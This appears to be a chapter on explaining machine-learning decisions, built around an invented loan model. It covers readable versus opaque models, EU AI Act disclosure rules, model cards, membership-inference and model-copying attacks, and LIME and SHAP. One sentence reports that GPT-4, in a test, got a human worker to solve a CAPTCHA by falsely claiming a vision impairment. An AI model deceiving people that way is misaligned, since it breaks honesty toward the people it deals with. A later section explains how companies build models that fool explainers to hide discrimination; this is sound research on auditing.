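**Proprietary value.** A company that charges for each prediction has little to sell if its model is simple enough to fit on an index card. Rudin considers this a major obstacle that only policy can remove, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then release to the public. This obstacle explains why companies prefer secrecy, but not why an applicant should accept it.

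**Images and text.** A list of weighted pixels would not help people understand an image classifier's decision. Rudin points to classifiers that instead compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as the throat of a particular species of sparrow, and are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that a decision tree cannot replace a language model. He proposes using the language model only to extract facts from documents and a separate, inspectable network of probabilities to reason about them. A lender could similarly use a language model to read payslips and the three-feature formula to make the decision. The language model could still misread payslips, and Leonelli acknowledges that translating language into well-defined variables is an unsolved problem.

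Suppose the lender replaces debt with a "financial stability score" bought from another firm. The formula is as short as before, but an applicant refused for low stability learns about as much from the letter as Kyle Behm learned from being rated "red". Rudin's claims are about features meaningful in themselves, so anyone who calls a model readable has to show that its inputs are readable too.

One objection to choosing a readable model is that an opaque one may give better outcomes. *Stop comparing spells* imagines a readable model that catches 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one that catches 85%. Among 200 such patients, the opaque model would catch 20 more. The paper replies that gaps like this often come from too little investment in the readable model. That may be so, but it doesn't answer the objection once a hospital has made a serious effort to improve its readable model.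 *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the view of Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever gives the best outcomes on average. The strength of the objection depends on how large the gap is and how many false alarms come with the extra detections.

### How accurate readable models are

Many comparisons use the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random one who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

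Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. Results on 40 datasets in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) agree. The explainable boosting machine had the highest mean AUC, 0.9188, against 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost, two opaque methods that add up many trees. The more compact models that the paper proposes lost some AUC, scoring 0.9105 and 0.9048.

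In the heart survey, Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured scores of 0.8430 for the explainable boosting machine, 0.8440 for the best opaque model and 0.8405 for plain logistic regression. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two inputs that were largely consequences of the illness, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, lowered every model's score by about 0.05.

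Simple models do much worse on other datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that missed cases and false alarms both lower. On one of its seven datasets, logistic regression scored 0.476, a decision tree 0.844 and XGBoost 0.942. Additive models do badly when the outcome depends on combinations of several inputs, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of readable methods across 79 classification datasets, so a lender has to try several.

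The newest opaque methods are harder for readable models to match. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. Such a model takes a lender's past loans and a new application and, without further training, predicts whether the applicant will default. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. Two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, and their advantage was largest on datasets with few loans or few defaults.

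*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It rates methods on 51 datasets with the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratings as of October 2026: 1,957 for the leading foundation model, 1,389 for CatBoost (another sum of trees), 1,220 for the explainable boosting machine and 949 for linear models, the last three after tuning. On these ratings, the explainable boosting machine should beat CatBoost on about 27% of datasets and the leader on 1% to 2%.

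Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a method could rate poorly even if it lost only by tiny margins. The leaderboard also reports how far the best result on each dataset improves on a given method. On average, the best error was 21% lower than the explainable boosting machine's, 17% lower than CatBoost's and 4% lower than the top-ranked method's. These differences are more than marginal. In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on noisy tabular problems. That fits the heart survey well but no longer holds as a general claim.

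### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name of a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He used it for the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as

R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the family of models we are considering, L(f) is a model's loss on the training data, f* is the best model, and ε is the extra loss we will tolerate. If the best loan model misclassifies 12% of past borrowers and ε is one percentage point, every model that misclassifies at most 13% belongs to the set of acceptable models. These models may classify the same applicant differently. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats such disagreement as a possible ground for reversing a decision.

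*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why the size of the Rashomon set matters. It treats each model as a point, with models that predict similarly lying close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, the simple model nearest the ball's centre lies inside the ball and is therefore also accurate. If the set contains four separate balls of this size, it contains at least four simple, accurate models.

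Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why noisy data lead to many models that are about equally good. Two borrowers with identical records may fare differently because one falls ill, so extra complexity in a model mostly fits chance events. A photograph of a chair, by contrast, always shows a chair, so complex networks can keep improving.

The argument shows that a simple model exists but not how to find it, which can be very hard. It also assumes that simple models come close to complex ones, which may fail when several inputs interact. Measuring the whole set is rarely practical, but Rudin suggests comparing very different algorithms, because they often perform alike when the set is large. All ten models in the heart survey had AUCs between 0.8395 and 0.8440. A lender that sees such similar results has good reason to keep looking for a readable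 model. The case for a readable model is weaker if one opaque method performs clearly better than the rest.

### What to record when choosing an opaque model

Rudin proposes that organisations introducing opaque models should have to report how accurate readable ones are. Their report should state which readable models the team tried, which inputs each one used and how much effort went into tuning them, because an opaque model's higher accuracy is weak evidence for choosing it if the team neglected the readable ones.

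The team also has to work out how many errors the gap between the models amounts to at the threshold it will use. In the heart survey, the explainable boosting machine and XGBoost each found about 85% of cases at the chosen threshold and correctly cleared 67.9% of people without the condition, so choosing XGBoost would have avoided almost no errors.

Suppose the invented lender tests its best additive model and a neural network on 10,000 past loans that it kept out of training.

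| Errors | Additive model | Neural network | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a borrower who defaults | 700 | 640 | 60 |
| Refuses a borrower who repays | 500 | 480 | 20 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,120 | 80 |

The network's error rate is 0.8 percentage points lower than the additive model's. To estimate how much of this gap could be due to chance, the lender counts the loans that only one of the models got wrong, say 400 for the additive model and 320 for the network. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(400 + 320), or about 53, so the network probably avoids between 27 and 133 errors per 10,000 loans.

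If a default costs the lender €5,000 and turning away a good borrower costs it €600, the network is worth 60 × €5,000 + 20 × €600 = €312,000 to the lender, nearly all of it from avoided defaults. Applicants face 20 fewer wrongful refusals, but may lose some of that benefit because mistakes are harder to spot. If 1% of entries are mistyped, about 300 of 10,000 three-entry applications contain a mistake. If 30 of these mistakes cause a wrongful refusal, and half of those applicants would have noticed the mistake in a readable calculation, hiding the calculation leaves 15 wrongful refusals uncorrected. The net benefit to applicants is then 5 fewer wrongful refusals.

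The record should therefore show who benefits as well as the total benefit. Even if the lender saves money, it still has a duty to give refused applicants true reasons.

Before accepting the gap in accuracy, the lender can use the network to improve the additive model. It might examine the 400 loans that only the additive model got wrong and find that many went to seasonal workers, whose debts peak just before their income arrives. Adding a term that combines debt with seasonal work might remove 60 of the 80 extra errors. The remaining difference of 20 would not be statistically significant in a test of this size, so the lender would have little reason to choose the network.

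## Publishing information about the system

The lender can publish information about whichever model it chooses before using it to decide any cases. How much it should publish depends on who will read it. Applicants mainly need to know that a model scores them and what information it uses. A bank that buys the model needs to know which borrowers the provider tested it on, and a regulator may need the training records.

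### Notices and labels

The simplest disclosure is a notice that people are dealing with a machine. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) calls for this notice so that people can decide whether to engage with the machine at all. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn at the start of the first interaction that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

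According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty covers only systems built for a genuine two-way exchange in which the AI itself communicates with the person. The lender's chat assistant therefore needs a notice, but its scoring model does not because it works in the background, even though it matters far more to the applicant. Other rules govern what the lender must tell the people it scores.

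Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated sound, images, video and text so that software can detect where they came from. For text, one method is the statistical watermark that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in 2023. Before choosing each word, the generator uses the preceding word to split its vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and then favours green words. A detector that knows the splitting rule counts the green words, g, in a text of T words. Ordinary text should contain about T/2, so the detector computes

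z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

A text with 140 green words out of 200 has z = 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. Fewer than one text in ten million would score that high by chance. If someone then rewrites half the text, about 70 green words remain and the new half adds about 50 by chance, for a total of 120, which lowers z to 2.8. About one in 400 ordinary texts reaches that score, so it would be weak grounds for accusing anyone.

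The deployer must separately inform people who have no detector. It must visibly or audibly label deepfakes, which are generated or altered images, audio or video that people could mistake for real. It must also label generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the substance or an editor controls the publication. The European Commission does not count a spell-check as review. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

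### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Researchers have proposed standard documents that, unlike a notice, give information about whether a system is any good. Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested in 2018 that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. A datasheet records why the data were collected, whom they describe, how they were obtained and cleaned, and which uses would be unsuitable. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which state what a model is for and how well it performs, with separate results for different groups of people.

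Raji and Yang (2019), in *ABOUT ML*, found that such templates ranged from one page to more than ten, but commonly asked where the data came from and what the model was meant to do. They found no record of what people affected by these systems would like to read in the completed templates. They also value the process of filling in the template. An analyst at the lender who has to write down who is missing from the training data will notice that it leaves out everyone the lender refused.

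Both entries below describe the invented loan model.

| Item | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supports responsible lending | Estimates whether a private applicant will repay a loan of up to €20,000; not tested on mortgages or business loans |
| Training data | Historical customer data | Loans granted from 2018 to 2023; includes nobody whom the lender refused |
| Inputs | Financial and employment information | Income, debt and years in current job |
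| Errors | 88% accurate | Wrong on 120 of 1,000 loans kept out of training: 10% of those to employees, 20% of those to self-employed people. Approving everyone would have been wrong on 200 |
| Use | One factor in our decisions | Refuses below a 50% estimated chance of repayment; a loan officer can overrule it, and did so in 3% of cases last year |
| Known weakness | No model is perfect | Gives low scores to people who recently changed jobs, whatever the reason |
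| Responsibility | Contact customer services | Names the head of credit risk, with an address and the date of the next review |

Every statement in the weak entry could be true. Its "88% accurate" is the same result as in the strong entry, but it omits that the model is wrong twice as often about self-employed people. It also gives no baseline, and if 88% of borrowers repaid, a lender could reach the same accuracy by approving everyone. The strong entry commits the lender to claims that an outsider could show to be false.

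Laboratories that build large general-purpose models publish system cards, which describe the model and its safeguards and report tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. In its March 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that during a test the model had got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a vision impairment. In the accompanying technical report, however, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the computing power used in training and how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

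### Public registers

Some governments list their algorithms in a public register, because a model card helps only people who know that the model exists, and people dealing with a government often don't. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers in 2020. Through its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the British government asks public bodies for a short summary in plain language and a longer record that covers the tool's owner, its data, its risks and its part in decisions. The tool's part in decisions matters most to an outsider, and the description has to be specific. If a tool "ranks applications, of which staff read the top 50 each week", a tenants' group can see that the application ranked 51st has to wait, which it could not learn from "helps staff manage housing applications".

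The AI Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring. The provider of the loan model would have to register it, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for such systems to 2 December 2027. The rules will not apply to systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. If a private lender installs its model in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the model may therefore never appear in the database.

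Providers must register a system whose use is on the list even if they conclude that it poses no significant risk. The European Parliament and Council deleted the requirement to summarise the grounds for that conclusion in order to simplify these entries. National authorities can still ask for the provider's full assessment, but the public can no longer read a summary of it in the database.

### What developers of large models must disclose

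A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, may end up in thousands of other companies' products. The EU has imposed documentation duties on the providers of such models since 2 August 2025, the date given in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, divides the information among three audiences:

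- The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, and national authorities can request technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results.
- Companies that want to build the model into their own systems receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The minimum in *Annex XII* includes the architecture, the number of parameters (the model's learned weights), and the type and origin of the training data.
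- The public gets a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on a template that the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as mandatory.

Providers that openly release a model and its weights under a free licence do not have to prepare the documents for authorities and companies, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish the summary for the public.

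California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly addresses catastrophic risks. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit these risks. For each new model, they must summarise their assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions. The Act does not require developers to describe their training data.

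### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies that build large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of disclosure, each with a note on what would satisfy it. To satisfy one of them, a company must name the five largest sources of a given kind of training data. The researchers asked companies for a report, compiled the information themselves for six companies, and let companies respond before finalizing the scores.

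The companies' average transparency score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects. Most published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a high test score may only mean that the model was trained on the questions.

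The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. It has fallen since then partly because the index changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced indicators, raised the standard for several others, and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. But some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs had published its training compute (6 × 10²³ operations, far below California's threshold) and energy use in 2024, but published neither in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

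Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Article 53 entitles business customers in the EU to these facts, so a company can comply with the law and still score zero. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, which suggests that firms disclose more when their customers can demand it.

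### Seeing and being able to act

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute an assumption behind much of this publishing, that people who look inside a system will understand it. They argue that a system's behaviour also depends on the institutions and people around it, and may change after anyone has looked. Disclosure also has little effect unless the people who receive it can make someone respond. If a company publishes evidence of harm and nothing happens, people may become cynical. Publishing can even hide information, when a company releases so much material that nobody finds the important page. It also leaves individuals to study every system they encounter.

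These are reasons not to treat disclosure as sufficient, but it can still help. Publicity about the Australian welfare algorithm helped people correct mistaken notices, though those people had a procedure for disputing a debt. The loan model's card would help self-employed applicants less. They could read that the model is wrong about one in five of them, but only a regulator, a court or the lender could do anything about it.

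Disclosure may also have too much influence on the people who read it. Hao Wang argued in 2022 that when credit scorers publish their criteria, people come to accept those criteria as the proper way to live and stop asking who chose them. If the lender publishes that each year in a job adds 0.20, applicants may stay in bad jobs and regard a colleague who leaves as irresponsible.

Reasons can also placate people without informing them. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, about as many as with a real reason. For a larger request, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed with a real one. A refused loan is closer to the larger request, so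 applicants may well notice that an explanation is empty, while users of a film recommender have less cause to look closely.

### Gaming

A lender that publishes its formula shows applicants how to game it. The refused applicant could move €6,000 of debt into a brother's name for a week, which would raise the score from −0.6 to zero and secure the loan. The model would then estimate a 50% chance of repayment, but the real chance would still be about 35%. Across 100 such borrowers, the lender would expect 50 defaults and get about 65. Paying off the €6,000 would raise the score just as much, but it would be odd to call that gaming, because the lender wants people to pay off debt.

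Colombia's government scored households for poverty, and those below 47 points qualified for benefits. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) found far more households just below this cutoff than just above it. The gap emerged around the time that local officials received the formula, and it was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. This suggests that politicians, more than poor families, were adjusting the answers. Keeping the formula from the public while giving it to officials therefore did not prevent manipulation. The better defence is to use inputs that someone else can verify, such as debts in a credit register, and inputs that are hard to change without becoming a better borrower.

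### Leaking the training data

A large network can fit its training records partly by memorising individuals. Suppose a lender's network gives a 97% chance of repayment to a borrower in its training records but 80% to a similar person who is not in them. Someone who knows Maria's income, debt and job history can submit them to the network and infer from a very high figure that she once borrowed from the lender. Researchers call this a membership inference attack.

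In 2017, Reza Shokri and colleagues tested attacks that infer whether a person's record was in a model's training data. They trained the models through Google's and Amazon's cloud services on the shopping records of 10,000 people. Half the people they tested the attack on were in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against the Google model and 74% against the Amazon one.

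That attack used only the probabilities that the models returned. In 2021 Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed that an attacker can also exploit explanations based on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. A network tends to be confident about records it has memorised, so small changes to them barely affect its output, and unusually small gradients suggest that a record was in the training data. Explanations by example are worse, because telling someone "You resemble this past borrower, who defaulted" directly reveals part of the training data. The three-feature formula carries little of this risk, because four numbers fitted to thousands of loans retain almost nothing about any one of them.

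### Copying the model

However, the formula is very easy to copy. If the lender writes that a debt of €12,000 took 1.2 off the score, a rival can divide 1.2 by 12 to get the weight, 0.10 per €1,000. A letter that lists all three contributions and the total reveals the whole formula. If the lender disclosed only probabilities, the rival could convert each one into a score with z = ln(p / (1 − p)) and would need four suitably chosen applications to solve for the four unknown numbers.

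More complicated models take longer to copy. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied a decision tree trained on German credit records from BigML, a commercial prediction service, using 1,150 queries in about ten and a half minutes. The service returned a confidence value with each prediction, which helped them tell the tree's endpoints apart. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that gradient explanations make copying much faster. For a linear model with 1,000 inputs, an attacker can read all 1,000 weights from a single gradient, but needs about 1,000 queries if the service returns only scores.

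Copying the system mainly hurts the provider, and applicants may gain if a rival offers the same loans more cheaply. But a copy also lets a fraudster test thousands of false applications in private before submitting one that works.

### Different access for different readers

The usual response to all three harms is tiered access, which gives the most sensitive information only to people who need it and must keep it confidential. Article 53 works this way, and the Act requires authorities to keep any trade secrets they receive confidential. The lender could publish its model card, give applicants the reasons for their own results, and let a regulator or an auditor inspect the training records on the lender's premises. It could also limit how many scores one person can request, which would have made Tramèr's 1,150 queries much harder.

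Tiers work only if the people with the most access have the staff, independence and authority to use what they see. Ananny and Crawford made this point about power. Tiers also can't keep a simple model secret if its owner must give people the true reasons for its decisions. A single complete letter to an applicant reveals the three-feature formula, even if the lender leaves it out of the model card. The lender should therefore assume that the formula will become public and choose inputs that still predict repayment once everyone knows them.

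## Attributing a decision to its inputs

A model card describes how the loan model behaves in general, but the refused applicant wants to know which inputs contributed to this refusal. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the model's output. The lender can calculate these shares directly from its three-feature formula, but for a neural network it has to estimate them with a post-hoc method, usually LIME or SHAP.

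### Fitting a simple formula near the applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates an opaque model in the neighbourhood of one case, and needs only the ability to send the model inputs and read its outputs. For the refused applicant, the lender would:

1. create several thousand altered copies of the application, with different incomes, debts and job histories;
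2. run each copy through the network and record its score;
3. give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real application;
4. fit a linear formula to the weighted scores, using only a few inputs.

The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. (For text, the copies leave out words, and for images they grey out patches.) LIME chooses the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

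Here f(z) is the network's score for copy z, D(z) is the copy's distance from the real application, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs used. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02, so the nearer copy counts about 40 times as much.

Someone has to choose σ, and the choice can change the explanation. Suppose the network subtracts 0.10 for each €1,000 of debt up to €15,000 and ignores any debt beyond that. Around the applicant's €12,000, a small σ gives a coefficient of about −0.10. A large σ also takes in debts above €15,000, where additional debt has no effect, and gives a coefficient closer to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear formula may fit if the model bends sharply even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

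LIME can be useful for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who saw this would not expect the classifier to work on other texts.

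### Dividing the score among the inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, uses a formula from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP the members are the inputs. One reveals them to the model one at a time, credits each with the change in the expected score when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. The share of input i is

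φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, and n is the number of inputs. v(S) is the expected output given only the inputs in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Averaging over the order in which inputs are added matters when inputs interact. Suppose a network subtracts 0.6 from the score of anyone who has both a debt above €10,000 and an income below €50,000, and we compare the applicant, who has both, with someone who has neither. Adding the debt first doesn't change the score, so the income gets the whole −0.6. In the other order, the debt gets the −0.6. The average for each is −0.3.

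Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the shares and the starting value add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: an absent input gets no share.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

LIME's usual weights break the first or third of these. But the proof applies only once someone has defined v(S). Most models cannot run with blanks in the application, so there is more than one reasonable way to define it.

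Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output among people who share the known values. This is hard to estimate, so they usually approximate it by filling in the unknown values from other people's records, as if the inputs were independent. Suppose the lender also records age, which the formula ignores but which reveals exactly how long each person has been in their job, and that the applicant's short time in the job lowers the output by 0.8 compared with the average applicant. Filling in the values independently gives time in the job −0.8 and age 0. Lundberg and Lee's own definition gives each of them −0.4, because learning either one reveals the other.

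Both results have a drawback. The first relies on scores for impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job, while the second attributes the refusal partly to an input that the formula never uses. A figure presented simply as "the Shapley value" of an input is therefore incomplete, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion groups S. Kernel SHAP samples some of them and fits a weighted linear formula, much as LIME does but with weights that recover the Shapley values. TreeSHAP, a faster method for sums of decision trees, gives exact results.

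### One refusal with three main reasons

For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP formula reduces to

share = weight × (applicant's value − comparison value)

The comparison value, or baseline, might come from the average applicant or from people under 30 whom the lender recently approved. Taking the terms directly from the formula is equivalent to comparing the applicant with someone who has no income, no debt and no time in a job.

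| | Against all zeros | Against the average applicant | Against approved applicants under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, years | 0, 0, 0 | 45, 8, 5 | 52, 9, 3 |
| Starting score | −2.0 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Share of income | +2.4 | −0.3 | −0.72 |
| Share of debt | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.30 |
| Share of years in job | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.40 |
| Applicant's score | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

In the second column, for example, the share attributed to years in the job is 0.20 × (1 − 5) = −0.8. All three columns add up correctly and describe the same model and the same person, but the main reason for the refusal is debt in the first column, years in the job in the second and income in the third.

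Each column is the answer to a different question, so none of them is simply the true reason. A loan officer who wonders what is unusual about this application can sensibly compare it with the average applicant. A 25-year-old who wonders why friends got loans learns more from the comparison with approved young people. The formula contains only weights and a starting value, so it does not determine whom an applicant should be compared with.

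Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if people fail to state which baseline they used or present the result as the only correct one. This is mathematically correct, but it overlooks the lender's incentives. A lender that would rather not admit to penalising people who change jobs can pick the last column and blame income. The lender should therefore choose a comparison before it sees the cases and name it in the letter: "Compared with our average applicant, your short time in your job lowered your score most."

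### Maps of important pixels

For images, the usual attribution is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes. It takes little computation but fails where the output has levelled off. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the output is 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034, so x looks almost irrelevant. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input and multiplies that average by the difference between them, which gives the full 0.993 when the baseline is 0. But if the baseline is a black image, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline, which is a problem for software that looks for dark moles.

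### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 21 said they often saw methods disagree about the same prediction. They cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, so Krishna and colleagues measured agreement on those. Feature agreement, for instance, is the fraction of the top k inputs that two explanations share. Two lists of five inputs with three in common score 0.6.

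Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs instead of seven. On images, agreement depended on whether the inputs were patches or pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over patches, whereas Integrated Gradients and a smoothed gradient method had one of 0.001 over pixels. The researchers also asked practitioners how they settled such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

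Some of this disagreement is easy to explain. The gradients of the lender's formula are its weights, 0.06, −0.10 and 0.20, so time in the job ranks first. Against a baseline of zeros, SHAP ranks income first. The gradient ranking also depends on the units, since measuring income in tens of thousands of euros would raise its weight to 0.6. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that two methods explain the same output with the same inputs and baseline, and then measuring how much of the difference comes from sampling, since only the remainder is real disagreement.

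*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a different remedy, which is to train the model for agreement between explanation methods as well as accuracy. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Instability

LIME may also explain the same decision differently each time it is run, because it draws its altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this randomness as a source of uncertainty in the result. The lender can detect the differences by running LIME again on the same application, and can usually reduce them by drawing more copies.

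Another way to test attribution maps is to retrain the model and compare the results. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points were all accurate, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. The maps may be faulty, or the networks may use different evidence, as equally accurate models in a Rashomon set can. Either way, a doctor should not treat one network's map as an established finding about the heart.

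### Maps that survive a scrambled model

A saliency map that traces the outline of a bird can look convincing without reflecting what the network learned, because a program that only finds edges would draw much the same outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, introduced two tests for this problem. In the first, the tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively through the network, and draws the map again. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. In the second, the tester trains the network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those from the network trained on the correct labels.

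*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced saliency maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data. Guided backpropagation alters the gradients as they pass back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that maps from methods that leave the gradients unaltered do change when the weights are randomized. The correlation between the original and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

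Defenders of the failed methods reply that the result depends on the task. If a photograph contains a single object, a good map and a bad one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects and trained networks to label only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object and passed the test. Failing the original test is therefore a warning sign but doesn't prove that a method is useless. Nor does passing prove much, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

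### Models built to hide a rule

LIME and Kernel SHAP both run a model on artificial profiles of people, which often don't resemble real ones. A dishonest company can exploit this by building a model that detects these profiles and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real applicants.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea with models that based their decisions only on race, for COMPAS and a dataset about crime in US communities, or only on gender, for German Credit. The harmless rule used a single unrelated input. LIME ranked that input first in every test case on the first two datasets and in 91% on German Credit. The deception also shifted SHAP's attribution away from the sensitive input in 84% of cases on COMPAS, 100% on the crime data and 85% on German Credit.

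SHAP was harder to fool in other respects. When the harmless rule combined two inputs, the deception kept race from being ranked first in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of cases in the crime data. The models built to deceive SHAP followed the discriminatory rule in only 75% to 91% of real cases, while those built to deceive LIME always followed it.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) proposes a defence in which the auditor collects real cases and checks whether the model treats each artificial query as it treats the most similar real cases. Frequent mismatches suggest deception, and discarding the suspicious answers exposes the hidden inputs. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests on real data, the method worked for both LIME and SHAP. Other researchers keep the artificial queries closer to real data, which makes them harder for the model to recognise.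 *SHLIME* (2025) combines LIME and SHAP, which makes sense because Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

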